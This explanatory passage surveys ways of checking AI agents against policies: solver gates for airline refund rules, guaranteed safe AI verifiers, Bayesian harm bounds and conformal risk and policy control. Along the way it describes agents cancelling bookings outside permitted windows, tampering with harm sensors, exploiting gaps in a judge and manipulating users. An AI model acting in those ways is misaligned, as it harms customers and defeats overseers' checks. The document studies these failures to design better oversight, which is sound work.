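A refund decision can go wrong because the formula misstates the policy, because somebody fed it a false fact, or because the policy leaves the case open. A solver notices some errors of each kind and misses others:

| Source of error | Solver can notice | Solver gives a confident verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | Two rules contradict each other, or two translations differ | One consistent formula with the wrong meaning |
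| Wrong fact | The cancellation comes before the booking | The record shows 20 hours when the true figure is 30 |
| Open policy | Compelling(r) is blank and affects the result | A model has entered "true" for a borderline reason |

The refund sentence is easy to mistranslate as "cancels within 24 hours, and either the flight is at least seven days away or the reason is compelling". A customer who cancels after three days because a parent has died would then get no refund. A solver checking this formula alone would not detect the mistake, because the formula contains no contradiction. A solver that also has the correct formula can return this customer as a case where the two differ. *MANTRA* (2026) describes a similar comparison, in which a solver returns a sequence of events that satisfies one generated description of a procedure but violates another. This kind of comparison cannot reveal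 a mistake that both translations share.

In the Ryanair test, the solver caught a misleading rule. The policy ruled out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later section made an exception for those denied boarding. The translation turned both statements into unconditional rules. When a test answer mentioned denied boarding, the system reported that the premises were impossible and displayed the two rules. An expert could then see that the first needed an exception.

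Yu and colleagues found a mistranslation that no consistency check would have caught. A telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the resulting rule blocked requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they should be sent. They found the error by replaying old conversations, where the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs. A rule that allows too much would be harder to find this way. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states that if a policy omits a condition, "runtime enforcement cannot recover the missing intent".

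Preventing errors of fact depends more on the source of the data than on the logic. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) reports a case in which an agent treated a booking more than 24 hours old as if it were still inside the refund window, then cancelled it. If the refund formula had taken the time from the agent's own statement, a solver could have proved that the refund was due. Reading the time from the booking record prevents this mistake. The predicate compelling(r) has no similar fix, because the record holds the customer's words but not whether they amount to a compelling reason. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes another gate whose checking procedure is formally proved, accordingly limits its guarantees to what follows from "the formal specification and trusted inputs".

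Some unclear cases only need a decision from the company that wrote the policy. Ryanair's policy did not make clear what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel, or whether a passenger who flew after a five-hour delay can still claim a refund. In an earlier version of Amazon's paper, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) wrote that "only humans with authority can provide the definitive interpretation". Once Ryanair decides these cases, or whether the seven days run from booking or cancellation, the formula can record the answer. Such gaps are common even in the data researchers use to test translation. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports removing 48% of the examples in its benchmark datasets because of ambiguities and inconsistencies.

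A refund request for a sister's wedding is harder to judge, because the airline may not have decided what counts as a compelling reason. A solver can report that the refund depends on compelling(r). But if the translating model adds "the customer has a compelling reason" as a premise, the answer "yes, you will get a refund" becomes valid, with the same proof as for a customer whose parent has died.

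### What the reported errors show

Supporters of translation argue that it makes errors visible and part of the policy exact. Critics can reply that it only moves the difficult judgments into the predicates. An audit by Yu and colleagues provides evidence for both views.

They compared their handwritten rules for counting violations with the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 159 state-changing calls. The two disagreed on 77. In 30 cases, the model had made a mistake that could be confirmed from the records. Four times, for example, it judged a booking made 23 hours earlier too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. In three cases, the rules had missed a real violation, and one case remained unresolved.

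The other 43 disagreements, more than half, were about what a confirmation means. In 24, the question was whether one "yes" from the customer covers several announced changes or only one. In the remaining 19, it was whether the agent had properly listed the details before asking. The rules did not test this because no program could check it, so these 19 cases might equally be attributed to an incomplete formula.

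The sample deliberately included many violations, and it cannot reveal mistakes that the model and the rules share. A newer model would probably make fewer of the 30 factual errors, but someone would still have to decide how many changes one "yes" covers. If it can cover several, the airline agent's violation rate without the gate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%.

The audit also shows how translated rules become easier to correct. It found that the handwritten rules had poorly covered two retail requirements, one about where refunds go and one about exchanging an item for itself. When Yu and colleagues added rules for these, the violation rate measured with the gate in place rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. They traced 21 of the 40 remaining violations to those two requirements, which the gate had never enforced. They found the gap only because they had asked for a second opinion, and until then the measured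 rate had been reassuringly low.

The evidence that difficulty moves into the predicates comes from systems that keep vague clauses as text. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model judges each clause and a solver combines the answers. On seven of ten legal and general language tasks, it was more accurate than prompting a model with a few examples. On one of the other three, it scored 33% against 72%. Where it did worse, the main cause seemed to be wrong judgments about individual clauses. Some errors came from the formula instead, when the annotation treated a list of examples as requirements.

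A model can misjudge a clause and still reach the right verdict. When Oh and colleagues examined one moderation policy in detail, the model misjudged at least one clause for most messages, but many of these errors did not change the verdict because the clauses were joined by "or". The refund policy has the same structure. Suppose 60% of requests meet the time conditions, and a model misjudges "compelling" in 10% of the rest. Then 4% of all refund decisions are wrong, all because of that predicate. The error rate would be 10% if the model misjudged one in ten of all requests. The airline's auditors also know to examine the 40% of requests that don't meet the time conditions.

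The airline might try to make the predicate easier to evaluate by listing five compelling reasons, such as a death in the family or a serious illness. The model would still have to judge whether what the customer said fits each reason, and "serious" is also vague. If the model wrongly accepts each reason 5% of the time, independently of the others, a customer with none of them has a 23% chance of getting a refund (1 − 0.95⁵).

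In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) try to improve the predicates themselves. Their system turns a policy into a program in which small language models answer narrow questions and ordinary code combines the answers. When a verdict is wrong, the system works backward to find which answers would have changed it, then rewrites the question or the code. The finished programs' verdicts vary much less across repeated runs than those of reasoning models. Mazza and Levi give up formal guarantees to handle "policies no solver accepts".

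The system learns which verdicts are wrong mostly from a stronger model that reads the whole policy, along with a small set of examples that people labelled. Such a program could approve the refund for the sister's wedding every time, and its record would show that the answer about the reason decided the case. The airline could trace the refund to that answer and change it, but the record would not show whether the stronger model's standard for a compelling reason matched the airline's.

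## Guaranteed safe AI: specifying harm for a whole domain

An airline's refund policy covers one business process, and staff can settle whatever the formula leaves open. Some researchers want mathematical guarantees for AI systems that run power grids or write critical software, where a mistake could hurt many people before anyone reviews it. These guarantees require a specification that covers everything the system might do in its domain.

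Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, grouped several such proposals under one name. A guaranteed safe AI system adds three components to the AI itself:

- a *world model*, which predicts how the AI's outputs would affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects in the terms of that model;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

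Formally, the specification is a function ψ(π, m) that assigns each pair of policy π and world model m a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a harmful outcome. The verifier computes or bounds this number, and the policy passes if the result falls within a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set that range by collective deliberation.

The proved controllers for cars and robots already have these components, but Dalrymple and colleagues want to use them in much more complicated settings. Their world model can be learned, and it can return a set of probability distributions when nobody knows which is right. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved to meet the specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, that lower bound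 is about 37%. There is no similar formula for a specification that omits a kind of harm.

### Eight ways to obtain a specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of this table adds what each would use to recognise a violation.

| Level | Where the specification comes from | What recognises a violation |
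|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is none | Nothing |
| 1 | People judge the system by their intuitions | Human judgment |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A learned judge |
| 3 | Experts write formulas for a few properties that are easy to formalise | An exact check |
| 4 | Logical formulas that use neural networks to recognise human concepts | An exact check for the logic, a learned judge for the concepts |
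| 5 | An AI assembles formulas from parts, and people audit every part | An exact check, if the auditors catch the mistakes |
| 6 | Experts write formulas for comprehensive safety properties | An exact check |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in every context | An exact check that covers all human values |

The exact checks apply to states of the world model. At level 3, for example, a program must be able to check whether any given state the model can represent breaks the rule, but the verifier may only bound the probability of reaching such a state. Constitutional Classifiers resemble level 2, and the specification networks for stop signs resemble level 4.

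Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications for controllers, but the task is harder in open-ended settings. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user's life, which the world model would have to include. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues also call harm "a vague predicate", since people disagree about whether some cases count as harm.

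A specification can be learned from human choices instead of written down, but even unlimited data of most kinds would fit many different reward functions. A measurable proxy for harm may match people's judgments well until an AI starts optimising against it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore warn that a specification may have to be very accurate if the AI is good at planning. They also require a specification that a system could, at least in principle, satisfy completely, because an AI that has done so has no reason to keep optimising.

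Designers can also use a conservative specification, which sets a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as that the AI has no incentive to influence anything outside its task. They then need an exact check only for this stricter condition, but it also blocks some harmless behaviour.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

A person can judge that an action made things worse without ranking every possible future. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility for the situation. Under this definition, an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and another available action would have led to a better outcome.

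Suppose a storm damages a power line, and the AI that runs the grid cuts off 2,000 homes to keep the rest supplied. This outcome has a utility of 0.6, and the default is 0.9. The AI caused no harm if its only alternative was to do nothing and let 10,000 homes lose power, which has a utility of 0.2, but it did cause harm if it could have started a spare generator and kept every home supplied.

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives a simpler form. The specification can set an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a world in which the AI does nothing. One way to write this is

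P(harm | the AI acts) − P(harm | the AI does nothing) ≤ ε.

Designers then don't have to compare good outcomes with one another or blame the AI for harm that would have happened anyway. But in the storm, cutting off 2,000 homes would pass this test even with the spare generator available, because doing nothing would have been worse. The result also depends on the baseline. If the AI has replaced the control room, "doing nothing" may guarantee a blackout, and almost any plan would pass. Using the control room's old procedure as the baseline would be stricter. With either baseline, somebody still has to decide which outcomes count as harmful.

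### Keeping a grid at 50 hertz

Designers can also list physical states that the system must not enter. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends this approach and gives managing electrical grids as a good use for it.

European grids run at about 50 hertz, meaning that the current completes 50 cycles per second. When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency starts to fall at a rate of roughly

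50 × ΔP / (2E) hertz per second,

where ΔP is the lost power in gigawatts and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators, in gigajoules.

Suppose the operator wants the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The largest station supplies 1.5 gigawatts, and if that station fails, batteries can replace all of its power after one second. If the generators store 150 gigajoules, the frequency falls by an acceptable 0.25 hertz before the batteries respond. On a windy night, with few large generators running, they might store only 60 gigajoules, and the frequency would fall by about 0.63 hertz, outside the permitted band. The generators need to store at least about 75 gigajoules to keep the frequency within the band.

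An AI that decides which generators run can therefore work under an exact rule: keep E above 75 gigajoules, with a small margin for the approximation. A program can test any plan against this rule. If the forecasts are uncertain, a verifier can bound the chance that the plan breaks the rule.

The rule doesn't specify who keeps their power. Disconnecting 1.5 gigawatts of customers corrects the frequency as well as the batteries do, and the formula gives the same result whether those customers are swimming pools or hospitals. It also omits electricity prices, pollution and overheated lines. An AI that minimises cost within the frequency limits might cut off the same town every time if that is cheapest. The operator could add an exact rule that protects a list of hospitals, but a rule that shares power cuts fairly would be harder to write because people disagree about what is fair.

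Ammann's reply also describes a way to reduce the verifier's work. The verifier checks only that the AI keeps the grid in a state from which a simple backup controller could recover. It can check a couple of steps at a time, without a proof about everything the AI might do later. The designers still need to define which states are safe to recover to.

This approach suits domains that scientists understand well and in which individual choices average out. Ammann, who defends the approach, does not recommend it for chatbots, because "natural language is such an open domain that formally specifying safety seems intractable". Ammann would therefore not expect it to handle the retailer's rule against pressuring customers.

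### When nobody knows which theory is true

Even for a grid, several theories may fit the data and predict different risks. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to bound the probability of harm without knowing which theory is right. Each theory τ starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior P(τ | D) as data D arrive. This update favours theories that predicted the data well.

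The guardrail could average the theories' forecasts of harm, weighted by their posteriors. But if the true theory is a minority view, the average may be far too low. The bound uses the most pessimistic forecast among the plausible theories instead:

P(harm | x, τ\*, D) ≤ max P(harm | x, τ, D), over all τ in M.

Here x is the situation and the proposed action, τ\* is the true theory, and M is the set of plausible theories. To form M, the guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose posterior probability is at least α times the sum of its own posterior probability and those of all theories ranked above it.

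Suppose three theories have posteriors of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the probability of harm under each is 0.1%, 2% and 40%, respectively. The weighted average is 2.6%. The bound is 2% if α is 10%, which excludes the least probable theory, and 40% if α is 4%, which includes it.

Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is smaller than δ × P(τ\*), where P(τ\*) is the true theory's prior, the bound holds for every action at every time with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof resembles the argument about the robot in the corridor. If the true theory generates the data, 1/P(τ\* | D) never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ × P(τ\*) and so stays above α, which keeps the theory in M.

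A simpler version works when the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution. The guardrail then uses only the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and forecast harm. With enough data, this gives a valid bound, but Bengio and colleagues do not establish how much is enough.

The test of the guardrails used a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Ten hidden yes-or-no settings determined the average payoffs, giving 1,024 possible theories of the machine. The machine exploded if a payoff exceeded a threshold, so an agent that sought high payoffs also risked explosions. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging. All the theories had equal priors, so a 95% guarantee would require α below about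 0.00005, where the guardrail is extremely cautious.

As with shields, the total risk can still be large when the risk of each action is limited. Even a guardrail that was given the true theory allowed many explosions when it permitted a 10% risk per action.

The bound can cover uncertainty about what harm means as well as about the world. Bengio and colleagues assume that the posterior includes the possible interpretations of the word, so each theory can combine an interpretation with an account of how the world works. If two interpretations agree on every case so far, the data leave their relative weights as they were in the prior. As long as both remain in M, the bound uses the more pessimistic one.

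This could help with tampering. Under one theory, the harm signal means that harm has occurred, and under another it means that a sensor has recorded harm. The two make the same predictions until the sensor fails or somebody interferes with it, so with a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both theories until then. If the theory about actual harm counts interference as harmful, an AI could avoid even a first act of tampering.

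But Bengio and colleagues leave open how to turn a rule in ordinary language into a variable whose probability a machine can estimate. Their proof also assumes that a true theory exists and has a prior probability above zero. There may be no true interpretation of "pressure" for the second reminder about the midnight discount. The guardrail could still block the reminder as a precaution because one plausible interpretation forbids it, but without a true interpretation, there would be no true probability of harm for the theorem to bound.

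### Can the proofs reach the real world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs of this kind will not cover the most serious AI threats. Engineers verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered only bugs in the program. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

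Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA. To prove that a sequence is harmless, researchers would have to specify fully what counts as harm and then, Dickson argues, simulate years of the sequence's effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being precise. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees may be right even if it can't predict the exact figure. To rule out infection by a virus, researchers could check whether any of its proteins would help it enter a human cell. If none would, the virus cannot infect anyone, so nobody needs to simulate a whole body. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts. However, the test covers only one kind of harm. Dickson points out that somebody could also use gene-editing tools to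 insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell.

Dickson also says the proponents believe in failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe objected that the specification may involve probabilities of harm, as it does in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework.

In the discussion below Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, argued that engineers can design systems to be verifiable and do not need to verify arbitrary programs. This approach also avoids the case in Pérez-Acle's theorem. Another commenter agreed that a program could carry a proof that it resists attack, because its intended behaviour is known, but saw no way to prove that the program would never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Such a proof would need a list of all the ways the rest of the world could go wrong. Asked separately whether anyone could prove that a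 system like the human brain would always act safely, Omohundro described the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure against AI attacks, for example by proving that a system does not leak its cryptographic keys. The rule against leaking keys is exact because it concerns one known system.

Manipulation is harder to specify. Ammann's reply proposes guaranteed safe AI for systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and a commenter asked how anyone would write a specification against that. Ammann's design partly avoids the need for one. If the verifier proves that an answer is both correct and unique, the AI can only give that answer or withhold it, which leaves very little room to influence anyone. This works for tasks with a formal statement and a single right answer, and the commenter asked what share of economically valuable work those tasks make up. In the talk *Formal Verification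 is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomed using AI to write verified software but did not consider it a substitute for AI safety work.

### Values that do not stay fixed

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) combines three arguments into a philosophical objection to any fixed account of human values. Data about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. Some values, such as liberty and equality, may have no common scale. An AI can also change the world so much that the words in its specification no longer fit. For example, a rule requiring a user's consent may seem clear until people trust an AI companion so much that they approve almost anything it suggests.

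This objection is strongest against level 7. A frequency limit does not require a common scale for liberty and equality, and its meaning will not change because people use AI. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor from outside. The argument about incomparable values also applies less to constraints than to goals, because a constraint can rule out some outcomes without ranking the rest. But constraints can conflict, and if the operator can prevent a grid collapse only by disconnecting a hospital, somebody has to decide which constraint to violate.

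The proponents' general defence is that other methods face the same difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, and Ammann adds that people can at least read and challenge an explicit one. Proponents would also let approval expire, so that an AI had to pass verification again before continuing and people had a chance to revise the specification. For Spizzirri, however, a specification that people replace on a schedule is still closed between revisions.

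In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young draws on computer science, information theory and engineering to argue that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical. If Young is right, exact rules for particular physical quantities would still be possible, but there would be reason to doubt that better tools alone can produce a complete account of harm.

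### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK funding body, has tried to put these ideas into practice since 2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million in funding, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. David Dalrymple, joint lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, designed the programme to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for a rule requiring powerful AI to act only through a verified gatekeeper.

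In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the next stage of a plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills themselves. ARIA chose to expand its open-source verification tools instead, and Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged".

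Ammann, by then the programme's director, set out the new plan in May 2026. It moved £18 million from machine learning to the tools, again because of the pace of AI progress. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA then offered teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build verified security products, which other teams would attack with AI tools.

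Ammann chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and the potential for progress is unusually high. An earlier US programme had shown that verified software could withstand determined attackers, even on a helicopter with people aboard, but the proofs took too much human labour for large systems. AI can now do much more of that work. The plan still includes energy, transport and medical devices at a later stage. Neural certificates are among the tools planned for systems too complex for conventional proofs.

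As AI takes over the search for proofs, a small trusted program can check each proof, however the AI found it. People still have to examine the specification and the proof's other assumptions. In Ammann's words, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". If a firewall's specification omits a type of connection, a firewall proven to meet it may still let that type through. ARIA therefore wants tools that show people surprising consequences of a specification before they approve it.

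Ammann's plan also includes research on how groups can agree on acceptable risks and combine their competing preferences. For the grid, such a process might determine which homes lose power first. The verifier could then check exactly whether the agreed order is followed, although residents who lost the argument might still consider it unfair.

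## Conformal methods: bounding the violation rate from labelled examples

Conformal methods need only a sample of cases that people have labelled as violations or as acceptable, whereas a proof that an AI system is safe needs a definition of every outcome the system must avoid. A short calculation from these labels sets a limit on the average rate of violations in future cases. The limit holds even if the judge that screens those cases is poor, but some violations still get through.

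Suppose the retailer trains a judge to score each message its agent drafts for pressure, from 0 to 1. The agent sends drafts that score below a cut-off and passes the rest to a member of staff. The retailer wants at most 2% of all drafts to contain pressure and be sent. A score of 0.02 may not mean a 2% chance that people would object, so the retailer can't simply set the cut-off at 0.02. It has to find out how the scores relate to people's labels.

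### Choosing the cut-off

The retailer first collects a calibration set of n drafts not used to train the judge, and people label each one. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose a cut-off from such labels. Let λ measure strictness, with a higher λ meaning a lower cut-off. The loss on a draft is 1 if the agent would send it and people labelled it as pressure, and 0 otherwise. The method works for any loss that never rises as λ increases and never exceeds some number B, which is 1 here. It also requires a strictest setting that always meets the target, such as sending nothing.

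The rule is to use the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the calibration set) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target rate.

With 1,000 labelled drafts and a target of 2%, the cut-off can let through at most 19 of the drafts labelled as pressure, since (19 + 1)/1,001 is just under 2%. If a cut-off of 0.60 lets through 20 of them and a cut-off of 0.59 lets through 19, the retailer uses 0.59. With fewer than 49 labelled drafts, the term B/(n + 1) alone exceeds 2%, so no cut-off satisfies the rule and the agent sends nothing.

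The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration drafts and the next draft would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one stable source satisfy this. The argument has four steps:

1. Imagine that people had labelled the next draft too. Let λ′ be the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 drafts is at most α.
2. The value of λ′ depends on which drafts are in the collection but not on their order. The next draft is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ′ is their average loss, which is at most α.
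3. The retailer doesn't know the next draft's label, so the rule assumes the worst possible loss, B. Any λ that passes under this assumption would also pass with the real label. The chosen λ is therefore at least as strict as λ′.
4. A stricter setting never increases the loss, so the expected loss at the chosen λ is also at most α.

This argument does not depend on the judge's accuracy. If the judge is poor, staff just have to handle more of the drafts. If the scores were random noise and 10% of drafts contained pressure, the agent could send only about a fifth of all drafts. The argument also needs no labels once the agent is running, when the system has only the judge's score.

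Step 4 fails for some natural measures of error. Suppose a chatbot's answer contains ten claims, one of them false, and a filter removes the claims with the lowest confidence scores. If a stricter filter removes five true claims, the share of false ones rises from 10% to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed losses of this kind for which the rule's expected loss is arbitrarily close to the maximum, B. They repair the rule by replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any stricter one, which restores the guarantee but can be very cautious. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, later split the proof into two parts. A loss that never rises as the setting gets stricter makes the choice of threshold stable, and this stability limits the risk. Other losses can therefore have a guarantee too, if the chosen threshold barely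 changes when one example changes.

### What an average rate allows

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the average is over the random calibration set as well as the next case. A retailer that labels only one set may by chance get a cut-off that lets through more than 2%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' test on images of the gut shows how much the rate can vary. A network marked the polyps in each image, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. They used 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. The loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, the loss exceeded 10% in about 45% of the splits, though some of this variation comes from measuring the loss on only 781 images.

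The average violation rate can also be low when the harm is concentrated in one group. If 5% of the retailer's customers are recently bereaved and the agent pressures 40% of them but no other customers, the overall rate is 2%. The retailer could calibrate separately for bereaved customers, but only if it knew who they were and had enough labelled conversations with them. An agent that drafts 100,000 messages a month could also send 2,000 that contain pressure and still meet the target. That may be tolerable for mild pressure, but it would be unacceptable for instructions on making a weapon.

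### How many cases the system must decline

The 2% target above is a share of all drafts, including those the agent doesn't send. A customer may care more about the rate among sent messages. If the agent sends only 40% of its drafts, a rate of 2% of all drafts means that 5% of sent messages contain pressure.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower limit on how often a system must decline to answer if it is to meet a target among the cases it does answer. Let μ be the violation rate with no filter, α the target and p the share of cases the system answers. Violations can make up at most a share α of the answered cases. Even if every declined case would have been a violation,

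μ ≤ αp + (1 − p).

Rearranging this gives the minimum share to decline:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

One of Kotte's examples is a large language model that finds names in text with an average error of 24%. To bring this down to 10%, it must decline at least 15.6% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, it would get 240 wrong. If it declines 156 of those and no others, 84 of the remaining 844 are wrong, about 10%. A smaller model with an error of 42% must decline at least 35.6% to reach the same 10%.

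These figures assume a perfect judge that declines only wrong answers. With a real judge, the system has to decline more cases, and if the scores are uninformative, declining more does not lower the error rate. The floor is a quick test of whether a target is realistic, since measuring μ takes only a labelled sample. Few targets were realistic in Kotte's experiments, which required 90% confidence that the error rate among answered cases was below the target. This is a stronger guarantee than an average over calibration sets. With targets of 20% or lower, the method met this requirement in only 51 to 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, depending on the statistical bound. All the certified combinations met their targets in the main test.

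### When the cases change

Exchangeability fails if future cases differ from the calibration set. For example, customers may behave differently during a January sale, or the retailer may start selling insurance.

In June 2026, Kotte reported that a threshold calibrated on one dataset and applied to another without new labels missed its 10% error target in 14 of 16 transfers. These transfers were hard because the models' error on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%. Even with a perfect judge, they would have had to decline between a third and four-fifths of cases to meet the target. A method that adjusts the threshold after each answer also missed the target in 14 transfers, at every step size Kotte tried. It worked much better when the data changed gradually. On data in time order, it missed the target in only 1 of 25 settings, while the fixed threshold missed it in 15.

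A third method met the target in all 16 transfers by declining whenever the evidence was too weak. However, it had to be given the correct label for every case, including the ones it declined. Kotte proved that no procedure that ever answers can guarantee the target if labels arrive only for answered cases and the data can change in any way. The retailer would therefore have to keep labelling drafts while the agent was running, even drafts that no customer saw.

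*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee with a similar requirement. Its example is a hospital whose contract limits failures to 5% of the answers its assistant releases. The hospital can't offset a bad week with other hospitals' results or with its own results over the rest of the year. The method keeps a running measure of the evidence that each candidate threshold is safe and uses the most permissive threshold with enough evidence. Under assumptions about how quickly the model and data change, the failure rate never exceeds the limit by more than a margin that shrinks as the assistant releases more answers. But a program has to check every answer for errors such as wrong doses, the guarantee covers only what that program can detect, and no such program exists for pressure.

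### Conformal Policy Control

The retailer can also cause a shift itself by retraining the agent to sell more. The new agent will write different messages, so the old labelled messages will no longer be a fair sample of what it writes. Like the Road Runner agent, the new agent might also settle on whatever behaviour the judge misses.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, deal with this kind of shift. They note that although the developer doesn't know how the world will respond to the new policy, it does know how likely each policy is to take any given action. Their method needs an old policy that already meets the target, labelled records of its behaviour, and the new policy. It then builds a compromise between the two:

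π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π_new(a | x), β × π_old(a | x)).

Here x is the situation and a is an action. Before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the compromise policy can give any action at most β times the probability that the old policy gives it. A very small β gives the old policy, and a very large β gives the new policy.

Suppose a customer is hesitating over the discount and the agent has three possible replies. With β = 2, the result is:

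| Reply | Old policy | New policy | Cap (2 × old) | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question only | 80% | 30% | 160% | 47% |
| Add one reminder | 18% | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| Add repeated reminders | 2% | 40% | 4% | 6% |

A language model can write too many different messages to list in such a table, so the system uses *rejection sampling*. It draws a reply from the new policy, accepts it with probability min(1, β × π_old/π_new), and draws again if the reply is rejected. In the example, it always accepts the first two kinds of reply but accepts repeated reminders only one time in ten. This test requires only the two policies' probabilities for the reply, so nothing has to judge whether the reply applies pressure. A quantilizer limits departures from trusted behaviour in a similar way, but without violation labels.

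The method uses the labels to choose β. If raters considered half of the repeated reminders to be pressure and had no objection to the other replies, the violation rate is 1% for the old policy, 20% for the new one and about 3.1% for the compromise. The retailer can estimate the compromise's rate from the old records alone by counting each repeated reminder 3.1 times, because the compromise produces them 3.1 times as often as the old policy. The method starts with a small β and raises it as long as the estimate stays within the target. It also adds an allowance for the next case, which it assumes to be a violation with the largest possible weight. Without that allowance, a 2% target would permit β = 1 in this example.

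Prinster and colleagues proved that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration record replaces another. If α is 2% and ε is 1%, the bound is about 3%. The proof uses exact weights, which take too long to compute in practice, so their experiments use approximations. Like conformal risk control, the method limits an average rate and doesn't show that any particular reply is safe. It also assumes that the situations the agent meets don't change.

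If the old agent almost never used a trick, the cap keeps it rare, even when training discovers that it earns a lot of reward. But the method can't correct wrong labels, so if raters overlooked a kind of pressure that the old agent used often, the new agent may use it even more.

### Where the labels came from

The first of Prinster and colleagues' three main experiments tested an extension of conformal risk control to losses that can rise as the threshold tightens. It did not involve a new policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, and GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims. A filter removed claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false, judged against a reference answer. The extended method starts at the strictest setting and relaxes it until the average loss first exceeds the target. It kept the share of false claims at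 or below every target tested and retained at least as many true claims as two older methods, often far more.

The second experiment tested policy control on a program that chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. The researchers invented the constraint, using a formula that was likely to forbid records that departed from the main pattern in the data. These were also the records to which the program gave highest priority. Policy control kept violations at the 20% target while the program's predictions improved. In some cases, its predictions became more accurate than an unconstrained program's, perhaps because the constrained program wasted fewer choices on forbidden records.

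In the third, a small language model proposed sequences of symbols in a simulation of molecule design. The test function itself determined whether each sequence was feasible. Without control, more than 80% of the model's proposals were soon infeasible. Policy control kept the rate of infeasible proposals near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% led to slightly better designs than no control. Such a high limit makes sense when a violation only wastes an evaluation, but this result provides little evidence of how useful an agent would be under the much lower limits that safety usually requires.

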